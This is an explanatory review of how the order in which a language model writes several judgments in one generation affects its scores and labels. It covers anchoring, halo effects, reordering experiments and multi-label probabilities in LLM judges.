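# Order effects when a language model lists several judgments in one generation

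## How one generation ties later judgments to earlier ones

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People now use these models for much routine judging, such as marking short exam answers, scoring summaries and flagging abusive comments. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Often its user wants several judgments at a time, such as five scores for one essay or a verdict on each of twenty-five comments. A joint query asks for all of them in a single call, while a separate query asks for one judgment and shows none of the others. Joint queries are cheaper because separate queries repeat the same instructions in every request, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Judged in Company*.

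A model answering a joint query writes its judgments one after another, in a sequence called the emission order. If it scores an essay for accuracy and then for style, the style score can depend on the accuracy score. In the opposite order, both scores might be different. Some of this dependence is sensible and some is error, and telling them apart takes a little probability theory.

### One token at a time

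Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The software can pick the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the chain rule of probability to write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of next-token probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

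Suppose the model has written "accuracy: 4, style:" and must now write a digit. It computes the probabilities for that digit from both the prompt and the "4". If the "4" were replaced with a "2", the model would compute new probabilities, which might or might not differ much from the old ones.

The same rule holds for whole judgments. Write x for the prompt, with its instructions and all the texts to judge, and y₁ to yₖ for the k judgments in their emission order. Then

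p(y₁, …, yₖ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Each factor conditions one judgment on the prompt and any earlier verdicts, so the first judgment depends on the prompt alone and the last also depends on all k − 1 verdicts before it. In a batch of twenty-five comments, the inputs to the twelfth verdict include the other twenty-four comments and the eleven verdicts already written. Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other items' texts the text channel and the influence of the earlier verdicts the verdict channel. Judging each item in a separate query removes both. When the judgments are several scores for a single text, there are no other items, so only the verdict channel remains, along with any effect of the other criteria's wording.

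The formula allows both kinds of influence but doesn't determine their size. Xie and Alanwar measure it by stopping a generation just before a verdict, editing the earlier text and reading the probabilities again.

### What "order effect" can mean

Researchers use this phrase for at least three phenomena, and results about one of them say little about the others.

The order of the material in the prompt can matter even when the model gives only one answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts at a time and asked which of two labels fitted the majority. When they rearranged the same texts, every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangements. The models generally did best when the texts with the majority label came first. A typical joint query holds far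 fewer than 2,000 texts, but the effect was still visible with 100.

The order of the answer options can also affect a judgment. A scoring guide may list its five grades from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, and some models favour a particular position in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the grades so that each appeared equally often in each position. A model with no position preference would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of short stories, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 26.4% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 29.3% of the time. Here too the model writes a single grade, so no earlier verdict is involved.

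Emission order is the order in which the model writes its judgments. Of the three, only emission order acts through the verdict channel.

Most experiments change the order of the questions and the order of the answers together, because a model normally answers questions in the order the prompt lists them. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores at once, the scores shifted. If the model worked down the list, the shift could have come from reading the criteria in a new order or from scoring them in a new order. Separating the two effects requires keeping the list fixed and changing only the instruction about the order of the answers.

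*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on contracts. The model had to label each of 17 statements about a contract. The contract and statements stayed the same, and only the requested answer order changed, with one target statement due either first or last. One model, GPT-5.6-Terra, instead sorted the statements by identifier in all 90 test answers under each condition. In one matched pair of answers, the target came fifteenth both times, but its label changed from the correct "not mentioned" to the incorrect "contradiction". The target's position in the output cannot explain that change, but the altered instruction or ordinary variation between runs might. An experimenter who had looked only at the requested order would have attributed the change to emission order, so the order the model actually used is worth checking.

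When a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, any provisional verdict in that reasoning precedes the whole final list. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces behind wrong answers from four models. In 72% of the traces, the model mainly went through consecutive texts from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200 of 2,000. For models that reason first, the order of judgments in the reasoning may be the one that matters, whatever the order of the final list.

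### A worked example with two labels

Suppose two labels, A and B, may each apply to a text. A model assigns a probability of 0.25 that both apply, 0.30 that only A applies, 0.35 that only B applies and 0.10 that neither applies. These probabilities add up to 1 and determine every other probability in the example, so the model is coherent.

If the model decides on A first, the probability of A is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, so greedy decoding writes "A: yes". Given that answer, the probability of B is 0.25 / 0.55, or about 0.45, which is below one half, so the model writes "B: no".

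If the model starts with B instead, the probability of B is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, so it writes "B: yes". The probability of A given B is 0.25 / 0.60, or about 0.42, so it writes "A: no", leaving B as the only yes.

Two separate queries give yet another answer. A has probability 0.55 and B has 0.60, so each query returns yes and the text gets both labels.

| Procedure | Answer | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of correct decisions, out of two |
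|---|---|---|---|
| Joint query, A first | A only | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Joint query, B first | B only | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Separate queries | A and B | 0.25 | 1.15 |

Order therefore matters even for a model whose probabilities contain no contradiction, because of the greedy choice. Once the model has written "A: yes", which had a probability of 55%, the calculation for B treats A as certain and leaves out the other 45%, where B is very likely (0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78). Sampling each label at random from the model's probabilities avoids this particular problem. A coherent model then returns "both" in a quarter of its answers, whichever label comes first, and a tally of many answers shows A in 55% of them and B in 60%.

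Machine-learning researchers met this difficulty long before LLM judges, in classifier chains, which use one yes/no classifier per label and give each classifier the outputs of the earlier ones as extra input. Teisseyre (2016), in *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning*, gives a two-label case in which choosing one label at a time selects a pair with probability 0.30 and misses one with probability 0.36, even though all the probabilities are correct. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, state that order stops mattering once the probabilities are the true ones and the search covers every combination of labels. With k labels there are 2ᵏ combinations, and Teisseyre puts the practical limit at about fifteen labels. Ordinary text generation follows a single path without considering alternatives.

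In the table, "B only" is the best answer if the complete label set must be right, and "both" is best if each label counts separately. In simulations with strongly dependent labels, *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) likewise found that choosing each label by its own probability did best on errors per label, while choosing the likeliest combination did best on exact matches. A joint query with greedy decoding does not guarantee the best answer by either measure. In this example, it finds the likeliest combination when B comes first but misses it when A comes first.

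The example also gives two confidences for B. When asked about B alone, the model gives it a probability of 0.60. This is its marginal confidence, the probability of a judgment averaged over the possible outcomes of the other judgments. After "A: yes", the model gives B a probability of 0.45, its conditional confidence. The marginal confidence is the sum of B's probabilities after each possible answer on A, each weighted by the probability of that answer, which here is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. Both figures are correct, but a user who reads the probability of the B token in a joint answer gets the conditional one and may easily mistake it for the marginal one.

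Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compared conditional and marginal probabilities as confidence scores. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety model that lists codes for the rules a text breaks. The conditional score was the probability of each code at the point where the model wrote it. For the marginal score, they followed many likely continuations and added up the probabilities of those that contained the code. They measured the quality of each score by AUROC, the chance that a text which breaks a rule scores higher than one which does not. On their synthetic texts, the marginal score reached 0.906 and the conditional score 0.777. On BeaverTails, an existing benchmark, the figures were 0.805 and 0.640. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause than conditioning, since a code that the model never writes has no conditional probability.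 Still, *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) reports a similar finding, that the probabilities at any one generation step do not reflect the model's confidence in each label.

### When the two orders contradict each other

The probabilities so far all came from one consistent set of four. A real model does not store such a set. It computes each conditional probability afresh from the preceding text, so the probabilities for one order need not agree with those for the other.

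Suppose that after "B: yes" the model gives A a probability of only 0.25, where coherence requires 0.42. With B first, the probability of both labels is then 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. With A first, it is still 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.25. The same two labels for the same text have different probabilities, so at least one must be wrong. *CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for testing this kind of consistency, gives a toy example with a larger gap, in which one order implies 0.81 and the other 0.01.

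Greedy decoding would hide the fault in the two-label example. After "B: yes", the model writes "A: no" when the probability of "A: yes" is 0.25, just as it would at 0.42, so the visible answers do not change. The labels can thus change with the order when the model is coherent and stay the same when it has become incoherent. Detecting incoherence requires comparing the probabilities.

In theory, the order of the judgments doesn't matter. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) notes that the chain rule can factor the joint distribution of K variables in K! ways, one for each ordering (6 for three labels, 120 for five). Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022) caution in *Conditional set generation using SEQ2SEQ models* that this equivalence is guaranteed only for true conditional probabilities, not for ones that a model has estimated from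 data.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that the probability of a text cannot depend on the direction in which its token probabilities are multiplied. They then trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience articles, with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. Forward and backward models agreed closely, with correlations above 0.99, but the forward models consistently gave the texts somewhat higher probability, and the gap grew with model size. The models trained on scrambled text did far worse. Whereas each of these models was trained on only one order, *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-2.1, a single model that can fill in tokens in any order. It found that the order changed the log-probability of a text by up to 0.49 nats per token, a factor of about 1.6 in the average probability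 of each token. Both studies measured tokens rather than judgments, and a short list of labels may be more consistent than running prose, but the results give little reason to assume that a model's probabilities for a list of judgments will be the same in every order.

Evidence closer to judging comes from models that state probabilities in words. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the averaging rule used above to recover B's 0.60. In separate calls, seven current models were asked for the probability of a claim, the probability of each possible state of some hidden fact, and the probability of the claim given each state. On average, the direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of the figures recomputed from their other answers. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two differed by roughly 7 to 9 points for probabilities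 near one half, and the discrepancies persisted across rewordings. In every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, as expected, since two different figures for one quantity cannot both be right. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger models revise their probabilities more consistently when evidence arrives, so the trend may well be favourable.

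Seeing earlier answers can help a model keep its later ones consistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for sets of answers that break the basic rules of probability, for example by adding up to more than 1. When each question had its own chat, violations turned up in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. The verdict channel presumably caused the drop, since a model that can see its earlier figures can make the next one fit them. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because if the first figure is too high, a later one has to be too low to fit it.

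### Evidence or error

An earlier label can carry information about a later one. A comment that contains a threat is more likely than most to be abusive as well, so a judge that ignored this would be less accurate. An earlier answer can also serve as an intermediate result. Read and colleagues illustrate this with two input bits and a simple classifier that can only add up weighted inputs. Such a classifier cannot compute whether exactly one bit is on. It can if it also receives the answer to an easier question, whether at least one bit is on, because twice that answer minus the sum of the two bits is 1 when exactly one bit is on and 0 otherwise. This is one reason why classifier chains often beat independent classifiers even when each label is scored separately.

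A classifier chain is trained on correct labels but receives its own predictions in use. Teisseyre writes that a false prediction can therefore pass down the chain, and that the labels at the end have the highest errors. An LLM judge is in a similar position. It bases its verdict on A on the same text it will use to judge B, so that verdict adds no outside evidence. The judge can legitimately use the verdict as an intermediate step in judging B, but it is an error to treat a 55% guess as certain or to let a score drift towards the previous one when the two criteria are unrelated.

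The case for dependence is much weaker when the items are unrelated. Whether one student's answer is correct has no bearing on whether another's is. Xie and Alanwar call a judge separable if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the item's position or the rest of the prompt, and that seems the right standard for marking exams. Earlier verdicts do help a judge apply the same strictness throughout, but if the first verdict is too strict, the rest become too strict as well.

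One possible sign that dependence between judgments has gone wrong is lower agreement with human labels when the model judges items jointly. Agreement bears directly on quality, but an average can hide many changed decisions. Xie and Alanwar express the flip rate, the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions, as the sum of the two conditions' error rates minus twice the share of items that both get wrong. If each condition errs on 30% of items, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 60% with no difference in accuracy.

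The other is a change of verdict under an arbitrary reordering. If a question has one right answer and the order carries no information, two different verdicts cannot both be correct, and an experimenter can establish this without human labels. The test does not reveal which verdict is wrong, or why. The coherent model in the two-label example fails it solely because of greedy decoding, so a failure shows a problem with the whole procedure, not necessarily with the model's probabilities. Some verdicts also change when an experimenter renames the items or rewords the instruction, so reordering has to cause more changes than that before the excess can be attributed to order. The order must also be arbitrary. Messages in a conversation have a natural sequence, and a judge that changes its verdict when they are scrambled may be reading them correctly.

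## Several quality scores for one text

The order of the criteria in a scoring guide is usually arbitrary, which makes multi-criterion scoring a good place to apply the reordering test.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score machine-written news summaries from the SummEval collection. Experts had scored each summary on coherence (whether the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). GPT-4 had to give all four scores in one answer, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores on the same two criteria.

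Part of this gap arises because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores bunched at one end of a scale tend to correlate weakly with anything. Even so, GPT-4 was in effect giving the same score for coherence and consistency. Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the coherence score pulled the consistency score towards it.

### Two explanations for one correlation

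Scores on different criteria can agree more than the criteria warrant. This is called a halo, and psychologists have documented it in human raters since Thorndike (1920). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike in support of scoring each criterion separately. Anchoring is one possible cause. Another is a general impression of the text that affects every score, regardless of what the judge has already written.

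These causes can produce the same correlation, so the correlation alone can't distinguish them. Suppose a judge holds unrelated opinions on coherence and consistency, but gives 83% of the weight in its consistency score to the coherence score it has just written. The two scores then correlate at about 0.98. The correlation is also about 0.98 if a judge forms a single impression of the summary and uses it for both scores, with an adjustment for each criterion that has 2% of the variance of the impression.

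Changing the order does distinguish the two judges. If consistency comes first, the anchored judge's consistency score is undistorted and its coherence score is distorted instead. The judge with the single impression gives the same scores as before.

Stureborg and colleagues ran such a test with GPT-3.5. The model again gave all four scores in one answer, but the researchers moved coherence from first place to second, third and fourth. They measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's tau, which is the share of summary pairs that the two sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. Tau was 0.400 with coherence in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth.

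This decline is better evidence of an order effect than the correlation, because the summaries, the criteria and the model stayed the same. A judge with one fixed impression would have shown no change. But the effect is small. Ignoring ties, the model and the experts agree on 70% of pairs at a tau of 0.400 and on 68% at 0.359. The decline is also uneven, and it concerns one criterion and a different model from the one that produced the 0.979. Anchoring may not be the cause, because a judge that became less careful further down the list would also produce a decline.

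Stureborg and colleagues allow that some influence from earlier scores may be welcome. The essay scorer in *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) learns to write its scores in one fixed order, and an answer in any other order counts as invalid. Such a model can learn from its training essays how the scores usually go together. A general-purpose model with a scoring prompt has had no such training, and its user can list the criteria in any order.

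### Every criterion in every slot

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger reordering test, using six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as judges. The judges scored 400 SummEval summaries on the four criteria above and 96 short stories from the HANNA collection on six criteria: coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, relevance and complexity. All scores ran from 1 to 5.

The researchers rotated the list of criteria and then rotated its reverse. With four criteria A, B, C and D, this gives the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and DCBA, CBAD, BADC and ADCB. Each criterion appears in each position twice. With six criteria, this method gives twelve orders.

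The design puts each criterion in each position equally often, but it doesn't balance which criterion comes just before it. In the eight orders above, B comes directly after A three times and after C three times, but never after D. If a judge's score depends mostly on the one it has just written, the measured shift will depend partly on which criteria were next to each other in the original list.

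To find out whether the slot mattered, Xu and colleagues used the Friedman test, which compares each text only with itself. Take one judge and its coherence scores. For each summary, the test ranks the four slots by the coherence score that the summary received there, and tied slots share the average of their ranks. A summary with scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 in slots one to four gives the ranks 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. A much worse summary with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1 gives the same ranks, so differences in quality between summaries drop out. If the slot has no effect, each slot's average rank over all the summaries should be close to 2.5. The test statistic measures how far the averages stray from that:

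Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σⱼ (r̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

Here N is the number of texts, k is the number of slots, and r̄ⱼ is the average rank of slot j. If the slot had no effect, Q would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time with four slots. With six slots, the corresponding threshold is 11.07.

Xu and colleagues ran 60 tests, one for each combination of six judges and ten criteria. They found 58 significant results, where chance alone would produce about three. All 24 tests on the summaries were significant, as were 34 of the 36 on the stories.

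The many significant results show that the effect is widespread, but not that it is large. With 400 summaries, even average ranks of 2.63, 2.50, 2.50 and 2.37 would pass the significance threshold. To measure the size of the effect, Xu and colleagues took each criterion's average score in each slot and subtracted the lowest average from the highest.

| Judge | Stories: average shift | Stories: largest shift | Summaries: average shift | Summaries: largest shift |
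|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The typical shift is about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and the largest is 0.80. These figures compare the best slot with the worst, so two orders picked at random would usually differ by less. Scores from larger models do not reliably shift less. Qwen3.5-27B shifted less on average than the smaller Qwen model, but Gemma-3-27B shifted twice as much as Gemma-3-12B on the summaries.

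How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. If moving a criterion lowers every text's score by the same amount, the ranking of the texts on that criterion stays the same. This may be why averaging over many orders detectably improved agreement with human ratings in only six of the twelve combinations of judge and dataset. The effect matters more when texts have to reach a pass mark, since a drop of half a point can fail many of them. It also matters more when the scores are used to compare one text's strengths and weaknesses, since a story can seem weaker on surprise than on empathy only because surprise came later in the list.

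The experiment shows that a criterion's position in the list affects its score, but not why. The order in which the model read the criteria and the order in which it scored them changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The prompt also forbade explanations, so each answer had one criterion and one digit per line, with only a criterion's name between one score and the next. If anchoring happens at all, this format favors it.

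The direction of the shifts could help to identify the cause. Under anchoring, a criterion that usually scores low should score higher when it follows high-scoring criteria, and one that usually scores high should score lower when it follows low-scoring criteria. If the judge instead grows stricter as it goes, every criterion should score lower towards the end of the list. The gap between the highest and lowest slot averages does not show the direction of a shift, so it is consistent with either explanation.

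Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports informal tests that the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran on about a dozen models. The average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when it came last than when it came earlier, which is 0.14 points for an average score of 4. Growing strictness would explain the drop, but so would anchoring on the scores for the other criteria, if those were lower.

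### When several criteria become one

A judge can also show a strong halo effect when it sees no earlier scores. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, gave their judges one criterion at a time, so no earlier score could influence a later one. GPT-3.5's scores for the four SummEval criteria still correlated with one another far more than the experts' scores did. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than their scores for the one in the prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-3.5 did but seemed to confuse the criteria even more.

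Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good texts, damaged them in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and recorded how far the scores fell. Human annotators checked which criteria each kind of damage ought to affect. Inserting a fact that contradicted the source lowered GPT-3.5's score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points on a five-point scale, as it should. It also lowered the score for grammar by 2.78 points, although the grammar was as good as before. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for grammar by 3.65 points and the score for coherence by 1.16 points.

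The model overreacted in the same way when the researchers left the criterion blank. They concluded that it has a default way of judging texts, which heavily penalizes bad grammar and contradictions whatever the criterion. This default closely resembles the single impression in the example above. It makes anchoring a less convincing explanation for most of the 0.979, though Hu and colleagues did not repeat that measurement.

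Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found a similar pattern in comparisons between chatbots. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a judge compares each chatbot's answer with a reference model's answer. In a single response, the judge gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. The researchers call this factor collapse, because the five criteria behave like one underlying factor.

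Some of that agreement probably reflected real differences in quality. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that can barely write and so would lose on almost any criterion. The instructions also stated that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which links those two criteria. When the judges scored each criterion separately, the absolute scores changed greatly but the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that joint scoring did not cause the collapse.

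Good agreement with human scores does not rule out a halo effect. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) compares two ways of predicting human scores for particular qualities of language learners' essays. When GPT-4.1 was asked to score complexity, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.848 with the human complexity scores. When it was asked for a single overall score instead, the correlation rose to 0.927. A human rater showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The rater's overall scores had a correlation of 0.763 with the other raters' pooled complexity scores, compared with 0.737 for the rater's own complexity scores.

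A judge can therefore do well on every criterion by reporting its overall impression each time. A model could reach some of the agreement on coherence that Stureborg and colleagues measured (a tau of 0.400) without judging coherence in particular.

### Do models show more halo than people?

The most careful comparison does not support the conclusion that the halo is much worse in models than in people, though the contrast between 0.979 and 0.315 suggests it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited twelve models as essay markers in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. The main set was 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, whose official marking guide has five criteria. A second set came from ASAP, a public collection of English essays that two trained raters had each marked independently.

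Raw correlations between scores are a poor measure of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument and a rater gives 160 for both, both residuals are +40. When a rater's residuals on different criteria keep rising and falling together, the rater's own overall opinion of each essay is affecting every score. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between these residuals.

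The twelve models' halo on the Brazilian essays averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison was with the trained raters of two ASAP essay sets, whose pooled halo was 0.148. The models' average was 0.116 higher, above the required difference of more than 0.10.

But the two figures came from different essays, in different languages, scored on different criteria. After seeing the result, Sunkavalli had eleven of the models score the two English sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and fitted one statistical model per set to the human and model scores together. This reversed the comparison. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model had a stronger halo than the more affected human rater on either set.

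The reversal isn't clear evidence in the models' favor either, because the human raters' halo depends on who else is in the calculation. It was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the calculation covered them alone, but the same scores gave values from 0.36 to 0.59 when the models were included. This is probably because the eleven models outweigh the two people in the estimate of how good an essay is. A person who rates an essay higher overall than the models do then has positive residuals on all the criteria at once, which the calculation counts as halo. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and calls for a new pre-registered study in which both groups score the same essays on the same criteria.

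The audit shows how much the human benchmark varies. Without correction for essay quality, the trained ASAP raters' scores on different criteria correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, far above the SummEval experts' 0.315. The models' uncorrected correlations on the Brazilian essays were 0.48 to 0.79, well below GPT-4's 0.979 on the summaries. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts in the early experiment therefore reflects that model and those summaries at least as much as any general difference between people and language models.

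Sunkavalli kept the order of the criteria fixed, so the audit measures halo from all causes together. An additional test roughly indicates how much comes from joint scoring. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. About half of the halo therefore remained without earlier scores in the context, which fits Hu and colleagues' results. The half that disappeared could have come from anchoring or from the presence of the other criteria in the prompt.

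### Explanations before the scores

Many scoring prompts require an explanation before each score. In principle, this should weaken anchoring, because when the model scores style, it can draw on its own remarks about style as well as the digit it gave for accuracy. Stureborg and colleagues' prompt required the score before the rationale, so the rationale could not have this effect on the score it accompanied. Even an explanation that precedes its own score comes after the scores for earlier criteria, which may influence it.

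The obvious experiment would repeat Xu and colleagues' rotations with and without explanations. They ran only the version without, which leaves indirect evidence.

Explanations can improve scores. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to analyse a summary before rating it, the average correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.52. But the model still confused criteria. Its analysis of fluency would include remarks about other qualities, which then affected the fluency score. Hu and colleagues also tried telling the model to consider only the stated criterion, having it list specific faults first, and having it check its rating afterwards. Some of these helped a little, but none worked consistently.

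Later models did no better in Feuer and colleagues' study. The judges wrote a short justification before every verdict and were explicitly told not to mix the criteria, but the correlations above 0.93 still appeared. More surprisingly, the overall verdict did not depend heavily on the five verdicts it was supposed to sum up, even though it came after them. For DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off, the five verdicts accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the overall verdict. Switching reasoning on raised that share to 29%, and for QwQ-32B it raised the share from 40% to 48%.

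Here the user wants later verdicts to depend on earlier ones, and reasoning seems to have strengthened that dependence. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B are rough, because between 8% and 40% of its verdicts were unreadable, depending on the set-up, and the researchers counted those as ties. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a later judgment always follows the earlier ones closely.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring more directly, though the earlier score was in the prompt and not one the judge had just written. Eight models scored fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt added that the answer was a revision and gave a score for a previous attempt, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition, with drops ranging from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B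 to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The mention of a revision and an attempt number may also have contributed to these drops.

On one summarisation task, the researchers also told GPT-4.1 to examine each criterion separately, with evidence, before settling on a score. The drop caused by the misleading note grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points, almost entirely because the analysis raised the score given without the note from 4.25 to 4.46. With the note, the score was 3.82 without analysis and 3.83 with it, so the analysis did not counteract the note's effect. In a separate test on business messages with human labels, a wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without step-by-step analysis and by 5.5 with it. The difference between these two reductions was well within the margin of error.

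Xu and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only in their experiments on the order of the answer options, where the judge gives a single score. Asking for a step-by-step check weakened the judge's preference for particular positions by about 8%. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced its preference considerably on the stories, but raising the effort to high brought some of the preference back.

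In the criterion-order experiment, the two GPT-OSS models reasoned before answering, even when the answer was not allowed to include an explanation, whereas the Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off. The GPT-OSS models' average shifts were 0.23 to 0.30 points, compared with 0.33 to 0.53 for Qwen. Reasoning may account for some of that difference, but Gemma-3-12B, which has no separate reasoning stage, shifted by only 0.21 to 0.30.

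## Choosing several labels for one text

In multi-label classification, a model assigns a text all the labels that apply, such as topics for a news story or codes for a medical note. A tweet may express joy, surprise, both or neither, and a typical prompt lists the possible emotions and asks for only those that apply. The model then decides which labels to write, in what order, and when to stop. A scoring prompt, by contrast, fixes the list of criteria, and the judge fills in a number for each one.

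The model chooses the order in which it lists the labels, so rearranging the prompt does not reliably change that order. Researchers have instead examined the model's probabilities as it writes each label, and have trained models on the same labels in different orders.

### Why labels compete

At each step, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For labels with logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label i is

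pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1, so one label's probability can rise only if others fall. That suits a question with one right answer. When a text can have several labels, joy and love may both be obviously present, yet they cannot both have a probability of 0.9.

The softmax also discards information about how well the labels fit overall, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 4, 4 and 0 for joy, love and anger give probabilities of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and logits of 0, 0 and −4 give exactly the same probabilities. A classifier built for tagging normally applies a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit separately, which gives joy and love about 0.98 each in the first case and 0.50 each in the second. Language models learn to predict the next token through a softmax, so only the differences between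 their logits are meaningful.

The softmax probabilities still correctly measure the chance that each label comes next. If a model has full confidence in both joy and love, and always writes joy first, it should give joy a probability near 1 at the first step and love a probability near 0. After "joy", the probability of love should jump to nearly 1. The first-step probability of love therefore doesn't measure the model's confidence that love applies.

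### What Llama does at each step

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, recorded these probabilities as Llama 3 models wrote their lists. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, each in a base version trained only to continue text, an instruct version trained further to follow requests, and a version fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task. Every prompt contained ten worked examples.

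The researchers used four datasets. SemEval contains English tweets with eleven possible emotions. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments, and the researchers merged its 27 emotions into seven. MFRC, also from Reddit, has six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority. Boxes is a set of artificial puzzles in which the model must work out which objects are in a box after a series of moves. The researchers did not fine-tune models on Boxes.

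Nearly all the probability usually went to a single label. On the tweets, the 8B base model most often gave its top label about 40%, while the 70B instruct and fine-tuned models gave theirs close to 100%. When these models generated a second label, the probability concentrated again on the new label. On Boxes, the top label's probability clustered near 100% at every step.

Such concentration can be reasonable for the puzzles. They have definite answers, and a good solver that lists objects in a regular order should be almost certain of the next one. Near-certainty is harder to justify for emotions, because human annotators often disagree about them.

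If the first-step probabilities ranked the labels by how well they fit the text, the label with the second-highest probability would usually come next. A different label came next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval and 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions, depending on the model. When the runner-up did not come next, it rarely appeared later either. In every model, at least 78.4% of these runners-up on SemEval and 91.3% on GoEmotions never appeared in the list, although the model wrote at least one other label.

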